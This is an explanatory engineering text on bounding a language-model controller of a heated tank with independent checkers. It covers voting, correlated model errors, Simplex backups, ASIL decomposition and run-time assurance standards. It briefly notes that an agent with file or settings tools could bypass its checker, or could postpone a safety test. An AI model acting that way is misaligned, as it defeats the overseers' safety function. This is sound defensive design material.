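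Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the individual programs' failures came from one bad program, which the other two in any group could outvote. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so choosing one of those would have worked at least as well as any vote.

### Does a vote among three AI models count?

Three computers running the tank's language model count as redundant hardware because the heater can keep receiving commands if one computer breaks. They add no hardware fault tolerance against a bad heater command, since the cause is in the model and not in a broken part. Three answers from one model can differ because of its built-in randomness, and a vote removes some of that variation. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) illustrates the limit of voting with a task that fails 5.5 percent of the time.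 In its simplest mathematical model, if the errors of repeated answers have a correlation of 0.12, shared failures keep the failure rate at or above 0.7 percent no matter how many votes are added.

Models from different companies differ in training and design, but they can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to share errors. More accurate models were too, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs, so more accurate models may not make better voters.

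Models' errors overlap similarly on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

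Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Voting cannot correct these errors because none of the models gave the right answer. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

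*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement close to the engineering pattern. Three models read official pages on chemicals and listed the hazard statements, and a program kept each statement that a majority reported. The best model made no errors in 90 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 87 and the weakest in 30 of 90. The vote failed in 1 of 90. It protected the output against the weaker models' errors, but a designer who knew which model was best would have gained nothing from it. The runs covered only nine substances, too few to rank the vote against the best model with confidence.

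The calculation also includes failures of the voter, which many textbook formulas leave out. A voter that failed on 5 percent of demands would largely cancel the advantage over the middle model. On the tank, a fourth language model that chose among three proposals would be an unreliable voter of this kind. A few lines of fixed code that take the middle of three heater settings would be much easier to check.

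None of these studies involved a safety function, but demands on a safety function come from unusual situations, where errors overlap most. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. The programs failed together more often than chance on ordinary inputs, and the excess was larger on inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed. A vote that works well at 60 °C may therefore be much less effective at 94 °C.

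### Diversity with measured dependence

Shared errors reduce the value of diversity without removing it. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The figure was 27 percent for programs from a single model, 44 percent for mixtures of models, and 59 percent for the least correlated pair of models. Changing the prompt made little difference, and no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. The study left out the largest models, but Chen found a similar pattern in a wider sample. At equal quality, groups of models with less correlated errors did better than groups with more correlated errors, but combinations rarely beat the best single model.

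Designers can also use diversity without a majority vote. Knight and Leveson noted that in the 1980s the Airbus A310's slat and flap control ran two different programs and disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe response to disagreement. The tank has one too, because the heater can switch off whenever two models propose very different settings. This check misses only errors in which both models are wrong in nearly the same way. The 87 percent agreement on wrong answers about Colombian law suggests that such errors could be common, at least when the models choose from a short list.

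*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures that overlap by taking all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) converts dependence between AI reviewers into a beta factor. It starts from an earlier finding that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, assumes that each misses 10 percent of faults, and arrives at a β of about 0.46. If the tank's two hardware channels shared 46 percent of their failures, adding the second channel would reduce the failure probability only from 0.0088 to about 0.004, which is still twice the target.

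Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. The tank's requirements are far less strict, but its designers could still go wrong by making the same assumption.

Suppose the designers replace the single model with three, each of which would send one unsafe command every two years. If the errors were independent, two of the three would agree on an unsafe command about once in eight million years, and the cut-off would seem unnecessary. If 5 percent of the unsafe commands were common to all three models, an unsafe command would pass the vote about once every 40 years. At 46 percent, one would pass about every four years, and the cut-off would still need SIL 2. To find out which case applies, the designers would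 have to count how often the models make the same unsafe proposal in situations close to the temperature limit.

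## Separating the model that proposes from the part that checks

Putting the safety requirement on a separate, simpler checker is more common than having several models vote. Several industries use such a checker, under different names. With voting, the tank would still depend on its cut-off.

In a monitor-actuator pair, the "actuator" is the complex component that computes a command, not the heater or motor that carries it out. The monitor can block the command. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, calls these parts the doer and the checker. Other car researchers use the term "safety cage". *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of how engineers verify machine learning, describes a cage proposed by Heckemann and colleagues that continuously monitors the sensor input. A carmaker could develop the complicated control function under ordinary quality management and only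 the simple cage to a higher ASIL. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* calls the wrapper around an unreliable AI function an "AI Safety Envelope".

Process plants have long kept safety functions separate from control. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, a safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic unit and valves or switches, apart from the system that runs the plant. It usually works as a trip and does not inspect commands. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the same idea in nuclear protection systems and in the mechanisms that trading venues use against extreme price movements.

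### One command, from the model to the heater

Suppose the tank's liquid is at 88 °C and the language model suggests "heater to 80 percent". A small program converts the text into a number from 0 to 100 and discards anything it cannot convert. The checker then reads its own thermometer. At 80 percent power the liquid warms by 0.16 °C per second, or 0.8 °C before the next reading, so the checker calculates 88.8 °C. This is below the trip point of 90 °C, so the checker passes the setting to the heater controller. At 89.5 °C the same suggestion would give 90.3 °C, so the checker would set the heater to zero.

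The checker also has to open the power switch whenever its thermometer reads 90 °C, whatever the last command was. Otherwise, if the model's computer crashed just after the checker passed the 80 percent setting, no new command would arrive for the checker to block, the heater would stay on, and the liquid would reach 95 °C in about 44 seconds. With the delays and errors assumed for the tank, the temperature check keeps the liquid at or below 94 °C, so it would be enough on its own to enforce the 95 °C limit. The command check mainly prevents unnecessary trips.

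| Part | Must be able to | Must not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Read the sensor values and the schedule, and suggest a setting | Send anything directly to the heater or the switch, change the trip point, or reset a trip |
| Converting program | Pass on a number from 0 to 100 with the time of the suggestion | Pass on free text or an outdated suggestion |
| Checker | Read its own thermometer, block any setting and open the switch | Accept a temperature or a limit from the model |
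| Heater controller | Apply the setting that the checker passes on | Accept settings from any other source |
| Power switch | Cut the power on the checker's signal, or if the connection to the checker fails | Close again before a person resets it |

The last column matters more with a language-model agent than with a conventional controller. A temperature loop has one output, but an agent may have tools for editing files or changing settings, and any of them could let it bypass the checker. Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* proposes an "Action Proposal Contract" as part of a robot architecture that keeps safety authority separate from the model.

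### When the model can stay outside the safety rules

The practical benefit of the separation is that designers can assign the whole integrity requirement to the checker and treat the proposer as non-safety-related, provided the checker is sufficiently independent and can always force a safe state. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) sets out the steps. Engineers analyse how the learned component and the monitor could fail together or cause each other to fail, and remove the underlying causes. The monitor then takes over the SIL or ASIL originally assigned to the learned component.

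The tank's cut-off has to meet SIL 2, but the language model has no integrity level. The designers still rely on the model for one number, the demand rate, which they assume is one unsafe command every two years, or about 17,500 hours. That interval is well short of HSE's 100,000-hour limit, so the assumption does not bring the model under the safety rules. The designers would still need evidence that the model meets the assumed rate.

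The harder condition to meet is that the monitor "can always force a safe state". *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies the pattern to an AI that estimates a battery's state of charge, says the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component. Otherwise the two share responsibility for safety, and the AI must meet some of the safety requirements itself. The tank's cut-off covers every way the heater can overheat the liquid. But if the inlet valve could admit liquid at 98 °C, switching off the heater would not help, and the model's valve commands would be safety-related until the designers added a second protection.

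Once the rule applies, a bad proposal usually causes lost production time rather than injury. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, describe this as turning a safety problem into a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous assurance. In one of their designs, a plant already has a verified safety function and a conventional controller. The engineers add an AI and a monitor that decides which of the two controllers runs the plant in each control cycle. The monitor is there to prevent needless trips. For safety, the engineers only have to show that the new parts cannot affect the existing safety function. The AI can keep learning while it runs.

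*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI that informs operators in a fuel-bunkering control room. A fault in the AI's monitoring or in the guard on its inputs may trigger an unnecessary action, but the separate safety function still works.

Aviation practice is stricter. If the protective parts meet DAL A, the complex function can normally drop to DAL C but no further. According to Fenn and colleagues, designers can use this reduction only once in a design, and must show that the monitor detects every failure condition of the AI under all operating conditions and that no such failure can disable the monitor. Isolation may keep the AI's failures from disabling the monitor, but Fenn and colleagues doubt that a learned function can meet DAL C or that a monitor can catch all its failures. An engineer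 who applied the tank's argument to an aircraft would therefore have to do much more work on the model itself.

### What independence requires

Engineers must look for cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes another to fail, as well as common-cause failures. Morikawa and Matsubara recommend a failure modes and effects analysis for both. Suppose the tank's designers want to save money by running the language model and the checker on one computer.

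| Shared resource | How the model could bring down the checker | How one cause could hit both | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A surge in the model's processors lowers the voltage and corrupts the checker's reading | The supply fails | A separate supply, and a switch that opens when it loses power |
| Memory | The model's software overwrites the trip point | A faulty memory chip corrupts both programs | Hardware memory protection or separate memory |
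| Processor | A long calculation delays the checker beyond its 5-second deadline | The processor freezes | A separate processor with a watchdog timer |
| Thermometer | The model's software recalibrates the sensor wrongly | The sensor drifts and reads low | A second thermometer, preferably of another type |
| Network and accounts | An agent edits the checker's settings | An intruder takes over both | No write access to the checker over the network |

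If the power supply fails, the model and the checker both stop, but the heating stops too, provided that the heater runs on the same supply or its switch opens without power. A frozen processor is worse because it stops the checker but can leave the heater at its last setting.

Even a few shared faults can make the tank miss its safety target of 0.001 overheating events a year. If one unsafe command in 100 came from a fault that also disabled the checker, the tank would overheat 0.005 times a year, five times the tolerable rate, even if the checker never failed in any other way. Shared faults have to account for well under one unsafe command in 500. The designers have to argue this from the structure of the system, because they expect only one unsafe command every two years, too few for operating experience to show it in any reasonable time.

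Chip makers now sell hardware for this purpose. NVIDIA advertises a robotics computer with memory protection, watchdogs, firewalls on the chip's internal network and monitors for clock, voltage and temperature. It says the chip also contains a safety unit with its own power rail and clocks, which it calls "maximally independent" of the chip's other components. Two units on one piece of silicon still share its package and cooling, and the design also includes a separate safety microcontroller on the circuit board. For the tank, a small separate controller costs little and makes several rows of the table much easier to address.

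### Splitting an ASIL

Carmakers have formal rules for dividing an integrity requirement between parts, a process known in ISO 26262 as ASIL decomposition. The standard permits three ways of splitting an ASIL D requirement, and the original level appears in brackets after each part's new level.

| Split of ASIL D | Least that a learned component in one of the parts would have to meet |
|---|---|
| C(D) + A(D) | ASIL A |
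| B(D) + B(D) | ASIL B |
| D(D) + QM(D) | Ordinary quality management |

If QM counts as 0 and A through D count as 1 through 4, each split adds up to 4. The split relaxes only the development requirements for each part. The complete function's targets for random hardware failures do not change, and engineers must still integrate and test the two parts together to ASIL D. All three splits require the parts to be sufficiently independent.

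In the first two splits, neither part has to meet the full level, but each must be able to satisfy the safety requirement by itself. A learned component in either position would need its own ASIL, which engineers have no agreed way to demonstrate. Under D(D) plus QM(D), the learned component contributes nothing to the safety argument. The conventional checker keeps the full ASIL D requirement, and the carmaker develops the learned component under its normal quality process. This split is the allocation rule in automotive notation, and Heckemann's safety cage would use it for an ASIL D function.

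*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building redundancy into the model, with separate encoders for cameras, laser scanners and other sources that feed one shared representation of the scene. If a camera fails, the other encoders can still supply information. The paper compares this design with the independent subsystems of ASIL decomposition, but leaves verifying independence to future work. The comparison fits the loss of a sensor better than an error in the model, because all the encoders feed the same learned stage and an error there affects every output.

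### The E-gas concept

Designers cannot always give the checker its own computer. Engine makers faced this problem when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with electronics, because a computing error could then make a car accelerate by itself. German manufacturers agreed on a three-level monitoring concept called E-gas, from "electronic gas pedal".

Level 1 is the normal control function, which reads the pedal and computes how far to open the throttle. Level 2 runs on the same processor and does a simpler check, comparing the highest engine torque that the pedal position justifies with the torque the engine is producing. If the engine produces too much, level 2 limits the torque or shuts off the throttle drive. Level 3 checks whether the processor still works. A separate monitoring chip sends it changing questions, which it must answer correctly and on time.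 If it does not, the chip disables the throttle's power stage through a path that bypasses the processor.

The questions have to change because a partly failed processor might keep sending a fixed "all well" signal. On the tank, level 1 would be the language model, level 2 a temperature check in protected memory on the same computer, and level 3 a cheap chip that can cut the heater's power. In the blog post *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer who has used the approach outside combustion-engine control writes that the core principles are the same there.

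In *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Agirre, Yarza and Abella adapt the concept to robots and other machines with built-in AI. They propose a modular reference architecture and apply it to three safety patterns on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI models. Each pattern builds on the one before and addresses more safety requirements. The design addresses dangers from both the AI model's limitations and faults in complicated chips that combine several kinds of processor.

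The E-gas levels address these two dangers separately. A fault-free processor can answer every level 3 question correctly while running a model that proposes 80 percent at 94 °C. Only level 2 can stop that command, so its limit has to be right.

### Aviation patterns, one by one

Fenn and colleagues examined which established and newly proposed aircraft architectures would still work with a neural network as the complex function. They argued from engineering principles and ran no experiments. Many of their examples concern perception, which is a harder test than the tank, where a thermometer measures the hazard directly.

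In a single-channel design, the network alone controls the aircraft function, so it must meet every safety requirement for that function, both the permitted failure rate and the development level. Fenn and colleagues consider this acceptable only where those requirements are minimal. In the tank example, this design would connect the language model directly to the heater.

An active monitor can disconnect the complex function or mark its output as invalid. This protects against wrong outputs, but nothing performs the function once it is disconnected. When the function is a neural network, the weakness is in the monitor's test. A simple range check would accept any heater setting from 0 to 100 percent, whatever the temperature. A monitor that receives only the outputs lacks the context to do better, and one that receives only the inputs has to predict the network's output. A third option is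 to give the monitor its own sensors so that it can detect conditions in which the network is known to perform badly. Critics object that an aircraft's main perception system will have better sensors than its monitor. The designers must also know in advance which conditions make the network perform badly.

The backup parallel design adds a second channel to deal with lost function. The complex function has to detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert the backup. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that learned functions can do this. A language model that confidently suggests the wrong setting hasn't detected a failure, so it won't suspend itself. Current designs therefore usually combine the backup with a monitor, which creates timing and switching problems.

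Value overriding replaces an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value. For example, a car might use a neural network to estimate tyre grip from camera images, and assume the road is icy whenever the network's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This works only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable, and a network can be wrong with high confidence, especially on inputs unlike its training data. Some versions also accept more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues judge that this conflicts with a fail-safe principle in aircraft regulation, which requires margins for unforeseen conditions. Adjusting the threshold this way is also circular, because the system often needs the same uncertain perception to judge the risk.

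A related pattern, function modification, changes every output by a calculated amount. In one example, a program enlarges the box that a network draws around an obstacle, and a mathematical proof guarantees that the larger box contains the whole object. The guarantee covers only obstacles that the network has detected, because there is no box to enlarge around an obstacle it misses completely.

Input partitioning assigns different situations to different channels. One experimental collision-avoidance system for drones uses neural networks for most inputs and a conventional lookup table where the networks perform poorly. Only one channel produces the output at any moment, so nothing catches its mistakes, and each channel has to meet the full requirement. The conventional backup must also be good enough to do the whole job, so the designers need a reason to use the networks at all. Here the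 networks save memory and power, but they add little to the safety argument.

Fenn and colleagues conclude that the older patterns remain valid in principle but need changes to suit the ways learned components fail. The monitor's extra complexity could also make them more expensive.

### How complex the checker has to be

A general objection to the doer/checker idea is that, to judge every proposed action correctly, a checker would have to predict the consequences at least as well as the model does. It would then be as complicated as the model, and it would be just as hard to prove that it works. Some designs have this problem. Fenn and colleagues note that monitors for unfamiliar inputs are often learned models themselves, and that decision logic that has to weigh uncertain evidence may be at least as hard to assure as the function it supervises.

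The usual reply is that a checker may block harmless actions as long as it never permits a dangerous one. A controller needs the recipe, the production schedule and perhaps the price of electricity to choose a good heater setting. The checker can rule out dangerous settings using only a temperature, the fastest possible heating rate and a limit, while assuming the worst about everything else.

This simplicity limits performance. A trip point of 90 °C rules out a mixture that has to reach 92 °C, although 92 °C is safe. A more intelligent checker is one remedy, and faster, more accurate equipment is another. If the designers took a reading every second, used a switch that opens within one second and halved the sensor error to 0.5 °C, the worst-case overshoot would fall from 4 °C to 1.9 °C. They could then raise the trip point to 93 °C without making the checker's program more complex.

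Winther and Fredriksen distinguish monitors that test the AI's outputs from monitors that check the state of the plant. An output monitor discards any action its rules do not accept, even if the action is better than anything a conventional controller would have chosen. A plant monitor leaves the AI more freedom because it can wait until the last safe moment to intervene. This works for the tank because its liquid warms by at most 1 °C between readings. It does not work if the harm is already irreversible by the time a sensor can detect it, for instance when a wrong valve command mixes two chemicals that react at once.

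Another way to keep the checker simple is to make the proposer supply evidence. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) summarises an architecture called Certified Control, in which the main controller attaches a certificate to each action with evidence that the action is safe. The monitor only has to verify the certificate, which is easier than finding a safe action. The evidence must come from data that the monitor can trust, such as raw readings from a laser scanner. A language model's written explanation of why a setting of 80 percent is safe would not qualify, because the same model could write an equally fluent explanation for a dangerous setting.

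Aniculaesei and colleagues' safety cage for delivery vehicles uses a conservative check that does not depend on what an obstacle is. It calculates the area the vehicle needs for braking from the speed and steering angle, and can trigger an emergency stop if a laser scanner detects anything in that area. They tested the cage on a model car and on a full-size vehicle on a test track. A second check rejects blurred camera images, but it would accept a sharp image that the driving software misinterprets.

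The reply to the objection is therefore strongest when a sensor can measure the hazard and stopping is safe. An emergency stop suits a slow delivery vehicle better than a car in fast motorway traffic, where braking for every doubtful object would cause collisions. Language-model agents pose a different problem because they can take many kinds of action. An agent that also managed the tank's maintenance schedule could postpone the yearly test of the power switch, and a temperature limit would not prevent this.

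## Switching to a backup controller

When a checker blocks the language model's setting for the tank heater, switching the heater off is good enough. But an aircraft or a walking robot needs continuous commands, so its designers add a backup controller, which is simpler and trusted, to take over when the checker rejects the proposer's command. The best-known example is the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha and colleagues. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues write in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025) that its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

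### How Simplex works

Simplex has three parts. The high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. The backup controller does the job less well, or only brings the equipment to a safe state, and engineers verify it in advance. The decision module, which is the checker in this pattern, chooses which of the two controls the equipment. It repeats the same steps in every control cycle:

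1. It reads the state of the equipment from the sensors.
2. It takes the command that the high-performance controller proposes and works out where the equipment would be one cycle later.
3. If the backup could still keep the equipment safe from there, the module passes the command on.
4. If not, the module discards the command and gives control to the backup.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls a command that fails this test unrecoverable and lists three ways to run the test. If the equipment behaves predictably, the module can simulate it for one cycle. If disturbances are possible, the module can compute every state the equipment might reach. Designers can also avoid prediction by shrinking the permitted region in advance by as much as the equipment can move in one cycle. A fixed trip point on the tank uses this third method.

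### Harmless now, or still recoverable

The test asks for more than the absence of harm so far. Phan and colleagues use a ground rover whose backup controller simply brakes as hard as it can:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × maximum deceleration)

Suppose the rover travels at 3 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 2.25 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 2 metres ahead, the backup can no longer prevent a collision, even though the rover has not hit anything yet. At 2 metres per second, the rover would need only 1 metre to stop, so the backup could still prevent a collision from the same position.

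The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the equipment out of every unsafe state from then on. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows state s under command a, and β(s) for the command the backup gives in state s. The recoverable region R is the largest set that meets two conditions:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

The second condition applies at every step, so if the backup takes over inside R, the system stays inside R. The module must switch to the backup whenever f(s, a) would lie outside R.

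A recoverable region defined this way is specific to one backup. If the rover could also swerve, it could avoid some obstacles that are too close for braking. The safe set, which contains every state from which some available action can still avoid the hazard, would then be larger than the recoverable region of the brakes-only backup. A more capable backup gives the proposer more freedom but is harder to verify.

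*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of determining whether a state is recoverable. In the explicit method, engineers compute the region of recoverable states beforehand, and the module checks whether the current state is inside it. In the implicit method, the module simulates the backup's manoeuvre during operation and checks that it ends somewhere safe. For complicated equipment, the explicit region quickly becomes too hard to compute, and the methods that do work may exclude many safe states. Simulation avoids computing the region, but its errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

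### The tank's switching threshold

For the tank, the explicit method only requires subtraction. The backup cuts the heater's power, and the designers work backwards from the limit, assuming the heater is at full power.

| Allowance | Size | Highest temperature left |
|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | – | 95 °C |
| Residual heat after the power is off | 1 °C | 94 °C |
| Heating while the power switch opens | 1 °C | 93 °C |
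| Heating before the next sample | 1 °C | 92 °C |
| Sensor error | 1 °C | 91 °C |

The decision module must therefore switch at a reading of 91 °C, not 95 °C. Liquid at 94 °C with the heater on full is harmless at that moment, but it will reach 96 °C even if the module immediately commands the power off. The recoverable region depends on the heater's state as well as the temperature, so liquid at 94 °C is recoverable if the heater is off and its residual heat is gone.

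The trip point of 90 °C used so far leaves one degree in reserve. The heating rate used to calculate this reserve, 0.2 °C per second, must be the rate for the smallest amount of liquid the tank may heat. If it were the rate for a full tank, a half-full one would warm about twice as fast. The two delays would then add 4 °C instead of 2 °C, and the liquid could reach 96 °C even with a trip at 90 °C. The language model also controls the inlet valve, so it could cause this situation without proposing an unusual heater setting.

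Designers could let the module wait longer by taking the heater setting into account. At 50 percent power the delays add only 1 °C, so the module could wait until 92 °C. But it would then depend on the heater controller actually applying 50 percent, which would make that controller part of the safety function. A fixed threshold that assumes full power avoids this dependence.

### Checking a stored plan instead of proving the backup

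Classic Simplex requires a proof, before the equipment runs, that the backup works from every state in the recoverable region. Engineers can compute a suitable backup and switching rule for equipment with linear behaviour and linear limits, but they have no direct method for most other equipment. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof. In its version, neither controller needs to be verified, and the backup may even be wrong.

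The decision module instead stores a sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe. In each cycle, the high-performance controller proposes one command, and the backup controller builds a candidate sequence that begins with it. The module simulates the candidate, including what happens if its last command continues forever. If the result is safe throughout, the module replaces the old sequence with the candidate and carries out the first command. If the candidate is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the old sequence.

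In the tank example, the language model could write the plan itself. When the sensor reads 88 °C, the model might propose "80 percent for one interval, then off". Allowing for sensor error, both delays and residual heat, the module calculates a peak of 91.6 °C and accepts the plan. Five seconds later the model proposes "80 percent for one interval, then 20 percent". Even 20 percent power could heat the liquid past 95 °C if it continued indefinitely, so the module rejects this plan and keeps the previous one, whose next command is "off".

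Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that this keeps the equipment safe whatever the two controllers output. The module starts with a safe sequence and only replaces it with another safe one, so the next command always comes from a safe sequence. A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so they also prove that the module never overrides the high-performance controller if that controller proposes only recoverable commands and the other two parts find and accept a safe sequence whenever one exists.

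In one simulation of Black-Box Simplex, 15 F-16 fighters steered by neural networks fly across a circle at the same time. When the networks have sole control, two aircraft collide. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 cross and stay 1,500 feet apart.

With this method, the decision module and its model of the equipment must be proven correct instead of the backup. If the simulated tank heats more slowly than the real one, the module will accept dangerous plans even though its proof is valid. Mehmood and colleagues answer that conventional control theory also assumes an accurate model. It does, but a fixed trip point needs only a few worst-case numbers, while a module that accepts arbitrary plans needs a model that holds for all of them. Black-Box Simplex adds complexity for little gain in the tank example, where "off" is always available and easy to verify. It is more useful for equipment like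 the group of aircraft, where no known backup provably works from every position.

### Giving control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the backup in traditional Simplex keeps control permanently once it takes over. One bad proposal would then end the language model's use on the tank until somebody intervened. But returning control too early could wear out the switch. If the module switched the heater off at 91 °C and returned control at 90.9 °C, the two controllers could alternate every few seconds.

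Neural Simplex, the variant that Phan and colleagues propose for learned controllers, adds a separate condition for returning control to the learned controller. The module can simulate the learned controller together with the equipment and return control if no new switch would occur within a set time. It can also simply wait until the equipment is far enough from the switching boundary. This second rule suits a language model better. Simulating the model would mean querying it repeatedly with imaginary readings, and because its outputs vary, its real answers might differ from the simulated ones. For the tank, the module could return control at 85 °C.

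Neural Simplex can also retrain the learned controller while the backup controls the equipment. The learned controller keeps proposing commands, which the equipment does not carry out, and the training program penalises the unrecoverable ones. Phan and colleagues compared this with a common alternative, in which a filter replaces each unrecoverable command during training and the controller learns from the replacement. They used each method for a million time steps to train controllers to balance a pendulum, then tested the controllers from 1,000 starting positions. The controllers trained with replacements produced an unrecoverable command in every test run, while those trained with penalties produced none.

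A pendulum is a small problem, but the result is relevant to the tank's demand rate. Designers cannot assume that a model trained behind a checker has learned to stay within the limit by itself. It might trigger the checker far more often than once every two years. If the model repeated the same bad proposal each time it regained control, it would also place a new demand on the safety function each time, so the module should stop returning control after a few failures and wait for a person.

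Hobbs and colleagues separate backups by purpose into recovery controllers, which only get the equipment out of danger, and reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the job. A backup that cuts the heater's power is a recovery controller, while a plain thermostat that finished the batch at 80 °C would be a reversionary one. Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to ask first whether a simple controller like the thermostat would be enough by itself, because a switching system adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers.

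### The aviation standard

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) turns the pattern into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It calls the method run-time assurance because protection during operation replaces or supplements evidence gathered during design.

| ASTM's term | Task | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Produces the normal output, without accepted evidence that it is safe | The language model |
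| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use them | A program that rejects malformed settings and impossible jumps in temperature |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the system is heading out of its safe state and selects a response | The comparison with 91 °C |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system within its bounds | Heater off, or the thermostat |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output at any time | The selector between the model's setting and the recovery function |

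The standard separates the threshold that triggers a recovery from the bounds that the system must never cross. On the tank, these are 91 °C and 95 °C. Crossing the threshold is expected, and the system may stay between the two values for a long time under the recovery function. Crossing the bounds means the whole protective system has failed. Designers must quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. The tank's 91 °C threshold comes from this calculation.

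They must also determine the system's coverage, the set of operating conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one recovery function can deal with it. ASTM permits use only within the computed coverage. Suppose the liquid drops below the level of the tank's thermometer. Cutting the power would still stop the heater, but the monitor now measures air, so this condition is outside the coverage and the heater must not run.

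Under the standard, developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is useful for language models, which suppliers replace often, but a new model can still change the demand rate. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function. The trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires.

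### Auto GCAS and the X-62A

The US Air Force has used this pattern for years, with a human pilot proposing the actions. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. If that path comes too close to the terrain in its digital map, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. In Simplex terms, it uses an implicit test with a single fixed backup.

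Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. His instructor called three times for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They feared that pilots would switch off a system that intervened needlessly, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From this, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They therefore had to set the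 threshold close to the edge of the recoverable region and rely on accurate predictions.

The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests represented real emergencies, the probability of failure per activation would be below about 0.002, with 95 percent confidence. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98 percent, which would mean about 33 failures in 1,670 activations, so the two figures must measure different things.

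The system had saved four pilots by May 2016. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, puts the total at ten pilots in nine aircraft, and Asia Times reports the same numbers from an Air Force Safety Center spokesman. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk had reported a projection that it would save ten people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life, so it had already met the projection for people by 2020.

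This is strong evidence for a simple, well-tested backup, but the way Auto GCAS handles subsystem failures would be wrong for an AI proposer. If a subsystem it depends on fails, Auto GCAS does not intervene, because a false manoeuvre could kill a pilot who is flying normally. The aircraft then relies on the pilot alone. If the tank's thermometer fails, the checker should intervene by cutting the heat, because nobody has reason to trust the language model alone.

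AI has served as the proposer on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In the Air Combat Evolution programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, learned agents flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. ASTM's architecture allows a person to serve as the recovery function in this way. However, a backup that never has to act provides little evidence of how well it would work. Few plants could also keep a trained operator watching a heater as closely as a test pilot watches an aircraft.

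### Neural networks on a pendulum and a rover

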